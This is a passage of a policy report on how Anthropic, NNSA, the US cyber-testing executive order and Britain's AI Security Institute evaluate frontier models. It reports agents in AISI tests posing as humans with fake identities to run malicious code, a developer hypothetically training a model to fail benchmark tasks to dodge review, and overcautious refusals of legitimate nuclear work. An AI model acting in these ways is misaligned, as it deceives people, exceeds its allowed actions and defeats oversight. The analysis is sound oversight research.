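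Anthropic could better estimate the filter's false-positive rate from its live service. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the share the filter flags is close to that rate. The company could publish this share without revealing the indicators or anyone's conversations. The technical post says the filter performed well on real traffic but gives no numbers.

### What happened on real traffic

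The filter produced no false positives in testing, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. On real traffic, however, it flagged some conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in the context of recent events in the Middle East. Anthropic described real traffic as "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts, which had been clear examples of either concerning or legitimate conversations.

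Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step that it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing the news. If a step like this dismissed 99 out of every 100 false alarms, another hypothetical figure, the table's 3,700 false alarms per real case would fall to 37. It might also dismiss some real cases, and it can't find anything the filter missed because it reviews only flagged conversations.

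The best evidence that the filter works came by accident. Some of Anthropic's red teamers were routinely testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the filter was running, and it flagged their conversations. This test was fairer than the synthetic one in an important respect, because the red teamers hadn't written their prompts to test the filter. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts they sent or whether the filter missed any, and someone who wanted weapons information would presumably try harder to look innocent.

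The filter's coverage also limits how much it can catch. In August 2025 it monitored only part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic didn't disclose how much. If it had covered 10%, a single dangerous conversation would have had about a 9.5% chance of being flagged. Someone who had 20 such conversations would have had an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if the chances were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a person who found wording that got past the filter could keep using it.

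### Objections to the filter

The most obvious weakness is the heavy use of synthetic prompts. Anthropic explains that neither side could share the real material, which is a good reason for using them but doesn't make the results more reliable. It also points out, more persuasively, that the filter went on to catch concerning content on the live service. That shows the filter catches some of what it should, but gives little evidence of how much it misses. To estimate the misses, Anthropic would have to check a sample of conversations that the filter had passed, or send in disguised test prompts and count how many it caught. The red teamers unintentionally did something close to the second test.

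Nearly all the expertise came from NNSA, which wrote the indicators, supplied the example prompts and checked the labels. The 96% therefore measures how well the filter agrees with NNSA. If the agency overlooked some way a person might use a chatbot to pursue a weapon, the gap would probably appear in the indicators, the test prompts and the label checks, and the filter could miss every such conversation and still score 96%.

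Anthropic presents the division of labour as a strength, with the government supplying knowledge of the subject and the company supplying technical skill. This is reasonable for the list, since it's hard to name a better American authority than NNSA. For the test, though, weapons scientists who had never seen the list could have written a separate set of prompts, which would have made the results more convincing.

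Outsiders also can't inspect the indicators, so they can't tell whether the filter looks for the right things or treats some subjects or groups of users unfairly. Publishing the indicators would make the filter easier to evade, which is a good reason to keep them private even apart from the secrecy law. But that leaves readers relying on figures from the company that built the filter and the agency that helped it.

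Anthropic's other published results can be hard to check too. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research organisation Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, partly because the results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

Anthropic has allowed much closer government inspection of some of its other safeguards without making everything public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red teamers had direct access to classifier scores. They could see how close an attack had come to succeeding and adjust the next one, which helped them find weaknesses faster. The published account of the nuclear filter describes NNSA staff checking whether the labels on a set of prepared prompts were correct,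 but not trying to get dangerous conversations past the filter.

There is some reason to think that determined testers would get past the filter. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office got around the safeguards of Claude and three rival chatbots, taking less than 12 hours with each. However, their scenarios involved explosives and the electrical grid, not nuclear weapons, and they ran too few trials to draw statistical conclusions.

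People with legitimate nuclear work have the opposite worry, that they will be refused help. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework, and cites the lack of false positives in the test as reassurance. Students asking about reactors are probably easy to recognise, but arms-control researchers, historians of the bomb and nuclear plant inspectors are harder cases because their questions resemble those of someone seeking a weapon. The results don't show how many of the 85 or so harmless prompts were like theirs.

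The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers, which could range from an automated second look to a closed account. Anthropic's post doesn't specify the consequences for nuclear conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, describes controlled exemptions from the company's filters for chemical and biological risks. A similar arrangement could help nuclear researchers who are willing to identify themselves, but a student with an occasional question probably wouldn't bother to apply.

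### Whether other developers adopted it

Someone Anthropic bans can open an account with another company, so the filter would do much more good if other developers used something similar. Anthropic has offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

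Other developers may not find the filter easy to copy. Anthropic's announcement refers to them building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests they would need the agency's help as well as a copy of the method. The company says it is making "these resources" available but does not specify whether they include the list of indicators. A developer without the list would have to recreate the part of the filter that depends on secret knowledge.

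No public evidence shows that another developer has adopted the filter. The Frontier Model Forum's page on its work on nuclear and radiological threats, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, linked to the Axios article on the filter in December 2025 but didn't name any member that used it. In January 2026, the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* summarised a year of research and workshops without reporting any adoption.

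The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody has adopted the filter. The Forum releases material on the subject only after expert review, because publishing could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. A company might also prefer not to tell users that it has such a filter.

The Frontier Model Forum held its workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and the experts there pointed out that the risks are difficult to assess without access to highly classified information. The Forum avoided this problem by studying the security of civilian nuclear plants and materials instead of weapons development. The experts worried most about theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage of a plant.

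A filter built to catch weapons development might not detect either. The Forum argues that it's hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own, because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material. A person planning a theft may need to know about guards and computer networks, and questions on those subjects can look much like questions about any other industrial site. The Forum therefore suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the plants' security.

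It mentions classifiers only as one of several possible measures, and its example is a classifier that flags keywords, which would be a crude version of what Anthropic says it built. A keyword filter would presumably have flagged far more conversations about the Middle East, since people discussing a nuclear crisis use many of the same words as people discussing how to build a bomb.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives nuclear weapons little prominence. The card sets two thresholds for dangerous weapons knowledge. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The card has no such threshold for nuclear weapons, and its table of contents doesn't mention them. The card is more than 190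 pages long and may mention the filter in passing, but its structure suggests that Anthropic's decision to release the model didn't depend on how well the filter worked.

The filter could also become outdated. Anthropic can keep running it without NNSA, but needs the agency's help to learn whether the indicators still cover the right things. The only two models NNSA is known to have red-teamed before writing the list date from 2024. Newer models can do much more, such as writing and running simulations, so people may use them in ways NNSA didn't anticipate. Salem's March 2026 report on the dispute between Trump and Anthropic cited the filter as an example of the company's work with NNSA, but it isn't clear whether the agency has helped revise it since then.

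## The secret US benchmark for cyber capabilities

The US government has set up a general procedure for testing models' cyberattack capabilities, whereas the nuclear filter came from an arrangement between one agency and one company. Executive Order 14409, a public document that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests for scoring and comparing models) and to offer developers a voluntary way to submit models for review. It leaves the working rules to a separate framework, which the White House finished by early August but had still not released in mid-October.

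### What Section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, assigns testing jointly to the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department. The order mentions NIST but not CAISI, NIST's testing centre.

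No agency is formally in charge. The Congressional Research Service lists NSA first for the benchmark and Treasury first for the scheme through which companies disclose their models. NSA will probably do most of the technical work, because its partners are poorly equipped for it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks in general, and that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

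The order's wording leaves unclear what NSA's director decides. The agencies must "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, and the next sentence has the director make "such a determination". That could mean choosing the threshold, or finding that a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. On a narrower reading, the three departments set the threshold together and the director only applies it. Either way, the director must consult the National Cyber Director (the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a veto. The order doesn't require written reasons for a decision or give the developer an appeal.

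The benchmark is supposed to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order doesn't define. A model might be very good at finding flaws in software but poor at combining them into a complete break-in, and it isn't clear which skill counts. The order also doesn't specify whether the NSA gets a version of the model with reduced safeguards. An ordinary version could score below the threshold just because it refuses tasks.

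A model's skill at hacking is also different from its tendency to hack without being asked, which the October guidance from NSA, CISA and CAISSI addresses. A model far above NSA's threshold might never hack unasked, and a weaker one might do it often.

A designation identifies the models that the government asks to see before release, but by itself it imposes no duty on a developer. It also marks the models as useful for defence, since another section of the order directs Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models where appropriate.

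### From a developer's question to 30 days' access

A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. NSA's director decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
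4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else, on a date that the order doesn't regulate.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and stay within the order's terms. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, Trump dropped that draft after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had left as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped delay the order and withdrew his opposition once the period was shortened.

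Even the full 30 days could leave little time for testing. Biden's 30-day limit for NNSA's nuclear evaluation did not count the time spent installing the model on a classified computer, but Trump's order has no such exclusion. It also has no provision for a test that is unfinished at the deadline, or for a developer who disagrees with the testers about how to fix a problem. The Brennan Center thinks the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would risk a legal and financial backlash.

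In return for access, the order promises "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (such as an official stealing the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't specify them. The order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, so a company whose unreleased model leaked from a government computer would have to rely on a separate contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects participants to face more probing questions about how they designed, trained and red-teamed their models.

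The last part of Section 3 provides that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This limits only what agencies can do under Section 3. A later section preserves their powers under other laws, so an agency that can already restrict a model's distribution, for example through export controls, can still do so.

### The unpublished framework

A few days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the review process would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. On 3 August, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was finished, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start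 using it.

The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself isn't, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House has defended withholding the framework by arguing that some aspects of the tests need to stay secret. A spokesperson added that materials being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, which covered a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the text.

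OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, so they know much more about it than the public does. Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) considers their absence a benefit to the large companies and reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. In August the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

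That exclusion slightly weakens the open-source developers' complaint, since they have less need of rules that don't apply to them. But it leaves a large gap in the programme. Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall published weights. The White House may have had a good reason for excluding these models, such as not wanting to burden small developers, but it hasn't explained it publicly.

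NSA's plans for the programme are known mainly from the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, who said on 27 August that it wanted access to every model. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), he said NSA was in talks with developers to carry out the order, but didn't confirm that any of them had given it an unreleased model or that the voluntary scheme was running. He also linked the request to NSA's own need for better technology. Access might mean using a company-hosted service, running the model in a government environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these would involve the benchmark, so his remark isn't evidence that NSA was about to test every model for danger.

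By September some form of government review was under way, and OpenAI had submitted Astra. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's testers until US agencies had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This explanation fits the order's rule that the government gets access before other trusted partners. But neither the government nor any developer is known to have announced a designation, so these reviews may have used other tests.

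*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that members of Congress were criticising an "ad-hoc" strategy. On 6 October, two Democratic senators asked officials how much industry had influenced the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A week later the framework's text was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

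The government's more recent announcements concern related subjects. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, and he also signed Executive Order 14434 on the term "super intelligence". Agencies don't have to rewrite earlier presidential actions (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name*, 2026), so Order 14409 keeps its original wording. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors will monitor the companies' own models and controls, and nothing in the announcement connects them with NSA's benchmark.

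A statement from the day before is more relevant to what the agencies could publish. NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies had together concluded that the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies didn't name the affected systems or mention the benchmark. But NSA did publish a conclusion about what AI models can do while withholding the details, and it could presumably do the same for a designation.

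### Whether the scheme is voluntary

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned the department of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the effect was to remove the models from public access altogether. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned, and told the government who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Critics concluded that developers now needed permission to release a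 powerful model, and that the scheme was voluntary in name only.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, made the charge before the framework existed. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it would really create an involuntary licensing regime, and saw the two episodes as confirmation. The article's most practical complaint is that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Officials didn't seem to know which safeguards would make them comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

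The administration could reasonably reply that neither restriction used the order's procedure, since the agencies still had weeks to build the benchmark. Commerce acted under export-control powers, and the order gives it only a consultative role in testing. OpenAI agreed to a request and waited less than two weeks for a broad launch. The exclusion of open-weight models is also evidence against a general licensing regime, because a government that wanted to approve every powerful model would be unlikely to exclude them.

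But a developer deciding whether to refuse a review has to consider everything the government might do in response, under any law. After 12 June, developers knew that Commerce could stop access to a model within days of the government deciding it was dangerous. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department had also shown how far officials might go against a company that refused them. A request from the same government is therefore hard to treat as optional, even if the official making it means no threat.

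The clearest evidence that the scheme was voluntary would be a developer that declined the review, released a very capable closed model and suffered no penalty. No such case is publicly known. The critics therefore have good grounds for their claim about the pressure on developers in June and July. Their claims about the framework are much less certain, because they haven't read it. If the framework contains a clear right to refuse, the White House could answer some of the criticism by publishing it.

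The critics accept some government control of AI models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Its main worry is that, under unpublished rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and secretly deny it to the other. The Brennan Center also wants the government to have enough leverage to slow or halt a release when the country's defences need time to catch up.

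Congress may take up some of this in 2027, after Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. The FRONTIER Act, a bill already under revision, would expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What secrecy protects

The argument over secrecy is easier to judge if it deals separately with the different things the government is withholding.

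| What the public can't see | Status in mid-October 2026 | Best reason for withholding it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Classified | They could reveal unfixed flaws and what NSA can detect | Outsiders can't check the tests |
| Threshold | Classified | A developer could train a model to score just below it | Developers can't plan around it |
| Framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Procedures might give hints about the tests | Some companies know the rules and others don't |
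| Criteria for trusted partners | None published | Detailed criteria might show which systems are weakest | Firms can't tell whether they qualify |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark's tasks. If a task required a model to break into a copy of a network through a flaw that the software's maker hadn't fixed, publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. If another task required the model to avoid a monitoring tool, attackers could learn from it which ways of avoiding the tool NSA already knows about, and look for a different one. Hickok, who criticizes the order in most other respects, accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark.

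Developers could also train their models on published tasks. The usual concern is inflated scores, but here a developer might want a low score to avoid a designation. It could train its model to refuse or fail the known tasks while leaving it just as good at similar attacks, and NSA would then miss a dangerous model. This is a good reason to keep the tasks private, but test writers outside government often keep theirs private without classifying them.

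The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. NSA could describe it in general terms, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and still keep every task secret. This description might help a developer aim just below the threshold, but much less than the tasks themselves would.

An unknown threshold makes planning difficult. A developer that doesn't know whether its next model will be covered can't tell customers when they will get it, or decide how early to prepare a copy for a classified network. The order partly solves this by letting developers ask about a model while they are still building it. It also directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", though engineers without security clearances couldn't read a classified assessment.

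The answers to developers' questions could also gradually reveal the threshold. Suppose a developer saves 15 versions of a model during training, each more capable than the last. The threshold might lie below all of them, above all of them or between any two neighbours, which makes 16 possibilities. If the developer always asks about the middle remaining version, each yes or no halves the possibilities, so four answers are enough to locate the threshold. In practice, capabilities don't fall neatly on one scale, and NSA could limit how often a developer may ask. A limit would protect the secret but would make planning harder.

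NSA judges models by a standard it sets itself. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the technical knowledge to catch mistakes. If NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without the 30-day review, and nobody could detect the error from the agency's own scores. The order's requirement to consult other officials offers some protection, but those officials may rely on NSA to interpret the results. The Federation still accepts that the benchmark should stay classified and that cleared agencies should make the final decision. It proposes adding outside assessors who already hold clearances and publishing criteria for trusted partners.

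The White House, on the other side, defends secrecy only for some aspects of testing and treats the framework as unclassified. So the two sides disagree more about the rules and who should check NSA's work than about the tasks.

Outside checks are more important because NSA wants the best models for its own work and its access to them isn't guaranteed. In June, parts of NSA lost the use of Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Because a designation leads to a request for early access, NSA has a reason to set the threshold low even if a higher one would be enough for safety. Nothing public suggests that it has done so. The order calls for "use" requirements on submitted models, which could limit NSA to testing them during the 30 days. The framework may contain such a limit, and the White House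 could publish that part without revealing anything about the tests.

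## British defence science and intelligence agencies in model testing

In Britain, a civilian organisation, UK AISI, tests AI models with support from the country's defence and intelligence agencies. In the American cyber programme, by contrast, the head of an intelligence agency decides which models the government should review. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, set out the British arrangement at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, where he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would assess the risks of frontier AI with Dstl and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect the country's computers, and the Laboratory for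 AI Security Research (LASR), then three months old.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its ties to the security agencies predate its new name. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that only governments can run national-security evaluations because these need "access to very sensitive knowledge". By May 2024, GCHQ's director and the deputy national security adviser sat on its advisory board, according to the AI Security Institute. Adam Beaumont, who was still its interim director in June 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's roughly 100 staff include former weapons inspectors and code breakers. These appointments bring in people who know the agencies' concerns, but they don't show what the agencies do in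 any particular test.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, announced LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. LASR (2024) named the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the company Plexal as the government's partners. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists GCHQ, NCSC, Dstl, the Foreign Office and UK AISI among the government participants. The government provided an initial £8.2 million and invited private companies to add to it, according to *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*. The same article says UK AISI "seems to cover a lot of the same ground".

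Protecting an AI system from attack overlaps somewhat with finding out what a model could do for an attacker, but they are different jobs. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to read its customers' emails, and someone hides instructions in an email that trick the chatbot into revealing account details. Researchers who work on protection would look for ways to make the chatbot ignore those instructions. Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities would ask whether the underlying model could help a criminal break into the bank's network, which it might do very well even if it resisted every hidden instruction.

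LASR describes its work mostly as protection. It aims to help organisations develop and use AI securely and to turn security research into products, according to its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* gives a wider mission of reducing risks "to and from AI". Risks from AI would include attackers who use it, and LASR does advise UK AISI on that subject. But no public source describes LASR testing a company's unreleased model for danger, so its presence in a list of partners is weak evidence that it does.

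British officials also use frontier models to look for software flaws in the government's own computers. They found more than 400 during a series of internal hackathons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Like the American exercise with Mythos, the hackathons tested the computers rather than the models.

### What each agency contributes

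Dstl's scientists at Porton Down study chemical agents and dangerous microbes to develop defences against them. They could therefore judge a model's answers about these weapons, much as NNSA's staff can judge answers about warheads. The most specific public statement of their role is in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where Kyle said that Dstl would help "assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI". Dual-use science, such as techniques for growing viruses, can be used for good or for harm.

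The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK discussed in May 2025, lists dual-use science as one of six risk areas. It describes the other five at some length but gives no details of dual-use science, Dstl's announced subject. In December 2025 the institute did report that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement by the science and technology department (DSIT). The announcement didn't mention Dstl.

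Dstl might only advise on which subjects matter, leaving UK AISI able to write and run the tests on ordinary computers. Or Dstl's scientists might mark a model's answers against secret facts, and the marked answers would then have to stay in a classified environment. Kyle's words fit either arrangement, and Dstl doesn't appear to have published an account of an actual test.

According to the research agenda, NCSC and LASR help the institute identify how attackers could use AI to cause serious harm, such as by attacking critical infrastructure. The institute then works out which skills a model would need for such an attack and how expert its user would have to be. It builds tests of those skills, the hardest of which require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. It had more than 80 automated tests when it wrote the agenda. Automated tests can underestimate what a skilled attacker would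 get out of a model, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also question the model by hand and measure how much help it needs to finish a task.

This process could let classified knowledge improve a test that contains no classified information. Suppose NCSC's analysts learn from a classified investigation how intruders reached a power company's control systems. They could tell UK AISI that this kind of intrusion matters, and the institute could build a practice network to test for it without learning which company was attacked or how NCSC found out. NNSA's list of warning signs for Claude worked similarly. However, the research agenda describes only the general division of labour, not what NCSC's staff pass on or whether they do any of the questioning.

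NCSC and the AI Security Institute have also published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI, according to the institute. In October 2026 ministers asked both to help develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. GCHQ supplies experts and advice through NCSC, LASR and people such as Beaumont, but no public statement describes the rest of the agency testing a model.

The Home Office helps the criminal misuse team work out how criminals might use AI. The institute's best-documented test in this area used questions it wrote with other parts of government. Some were openly criminal, such as a request for help embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The institute reworded or repeated the questions to make a large set, put them to several models, and had a language model sort the replies into substantial answers,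 insubstantial answers and refusals.

That test measures how willing a model is to help a criminal, which isn't the same as uplift. A long, confident reply about embezzlement would count as substantial even if a criminal could find better advice online. The institute acknowledges that the test covered only compliance, used only text and asked each question without any follow-up. It planned a study that would come much closer to measuring uplift, comparing people who had a model with people who had only internet search and marking their work against criteria written by subject experts.

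The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains British warheads, would be the natural counterpart to the American weapons laboratories. Neither UK AISI's published list of partners nor LASR's includes it, and ministers usually describe the institute's weapons work as chemical and biological. The establishment may be advising in secret, or Britain may leave the testing of models for nuclear risks to NNSA, because British scientists would probably need American permission to use shared weapons data to evaluate a company's model.

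### From a model to a minister

In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that, during its cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken actions nobody had asked for. In the worst incident, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get someone's approval to run malicious code on a live website. This case shows more than any other about how test findings reach ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the actions failed and that the institute stopped them quickly.

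| Step | What is known | Status for these tests |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI receives the models | The public couldn't use the versions it tested | Documented |
| Security specialists help choose the tests | NCSC and LASR help identify cyber risks in general | Inferred |
| Experts judge the results | The institute detected the agents' behaviour | Documented for the institute, unknown for NCSC |
| The developers learn of the finding | The institute's policy is to share findings with developers | Inferred |
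| Ministers learn of it | Narayan commented the day after the institute's post | Documented |
| The public learns of it | The institute described the incidents on its blog | Documented |

The agents in these tests could reach real people and a real website, so the tests can't have run on an isolated classified network. UK AISI therefore does at least some of its cyber testing of unreleased model versions on internet-connected computers. It or GCHQ may run other tests on classified computers, but the best-documented British example is not a classified test in the sense that NNSA's work on Claude was.

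The developers almost certainly heard about the finding, though this is an inference based on their relationship with the institute, which relies on them for access and describes itself as their independent technical partner.

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. Burnham quoted their letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. This was a broad judgement rather than the result of a particular test. The letter shows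 that the institute can warn the prime minister without going through an intelligence agency.

Some findings probably never become public. The AI Security Institute says it ran exercises and briefings for national-security partners in 2025 to help them plan for what AI might soon be able to do. It also says in its research agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

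### A civilian institute or a security agency in the lead

In January 2026 an MP asked in a written question whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that would trigger action. Narayan replied that the Home Office, Foreign Office, Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence manage those risks, including by defining thresholds for harm. His department, which oversees UK AISI, does not set them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

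Britain separates measuring a model's dangers from deciding how much danger is acceptable. In the American cyber scheme, NSA will probably do both, and its wish to use the best models itself could affect where it sets the limit. GCHQ has the same incentive. At the launch of LASR, McFadden said that AI "presents opportunities for intelligence agencies" (ADS, *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, 2024). UK AISI does not collect intelligence, so it has less reason to let an agency's wish to use a model influence a test.

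The British separation has a serious weakness. Narayan said who was responsible for thresholds but not whether any existed. Four departments share the job, so it's hard to know who would act if the institute found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The American threshold is secret, but its consequence, a request for early access, is public. UK AISI is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a developer could release a model despite an alarming result from the institute. A developer in the American scheme could do the same, at least on paper.

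A civilian institute can publish its results more easily than an intelligence agency can. UK AISI reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, whereas the NSA's scores are classified. Developers may also be more willing to give a model with reduced safeguards to an organisation that doesn't conduct hacking operations, although no developer has publicly given this as a reason.

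The best argument for putting a security agency in charge of testing is that its staff can use everything they know. If NSA has secretly found a flaw in widely used software, it can test whether a model finds the same flaw. NCSC could presumably make a similar test, but it couldn't hand the task to UK AISI's uncleared staff or put it on a computer connected to the internet. The institute would have to use a substitute task, and a model might pass one and fail the other.

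How much the institute loses in this way depends on how many of its staff have clearances and whether it has classified computers of its own, neither of which is public. Staff who came from the intelligence agencies may well still be cleared. British and American arrangements differ most on cyberattacks. CAISI, like UK AISI, is a civilian office, and it convenes security agencies through TRAINS much as UK AISI works with NCSC and Dstl. Before Executive Order 14409, the two countries' arrangements looked fairly similar, except that NNSA was testing for nuclear risk.

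Britain's approach seems better for informing the public and for keeping the tester independent of the agencies that want to use the models. America's is probably better for tests whose tasks are secret. Outsiders can't judge which approach finds more dangers, because they would need both countries' results on the same model.

### Sharing findings with the United States

UK AISI names the US government as one of the main recipients of its research, alongside other British departments and national-security partners. When it announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, it said one aim was to work closely with its American counterpart. Its founding paper included a commitment to share results with other countries where this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately". No public document explains who decides whether those conditions are met, or how often American agencies share their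 own findings with the institute.

A British agreement with Norway may indicate how Britain shares sensitive test results with other governments. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, sets out plans to explore sharing good practice in AI testing, with the cybersecurity part going through NCSC and its Norwegian counterpart. Britain and the United States could similarly use GCHQ and NSA, which have exchanged intelligence since the 1940s and so have secure ways to pass on a cyber finding that UK AISI and CAISI couldn't discuss on ordinary computers. This is an inference, since neither GCHQ nor NSA has said that it shares results from AI tests.

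The known restrictions in 2026 were on access to models rather than to findings. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access for pre-release testing, the first time it had excluded the institute from testing one of its models. De Zoete explained in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro.

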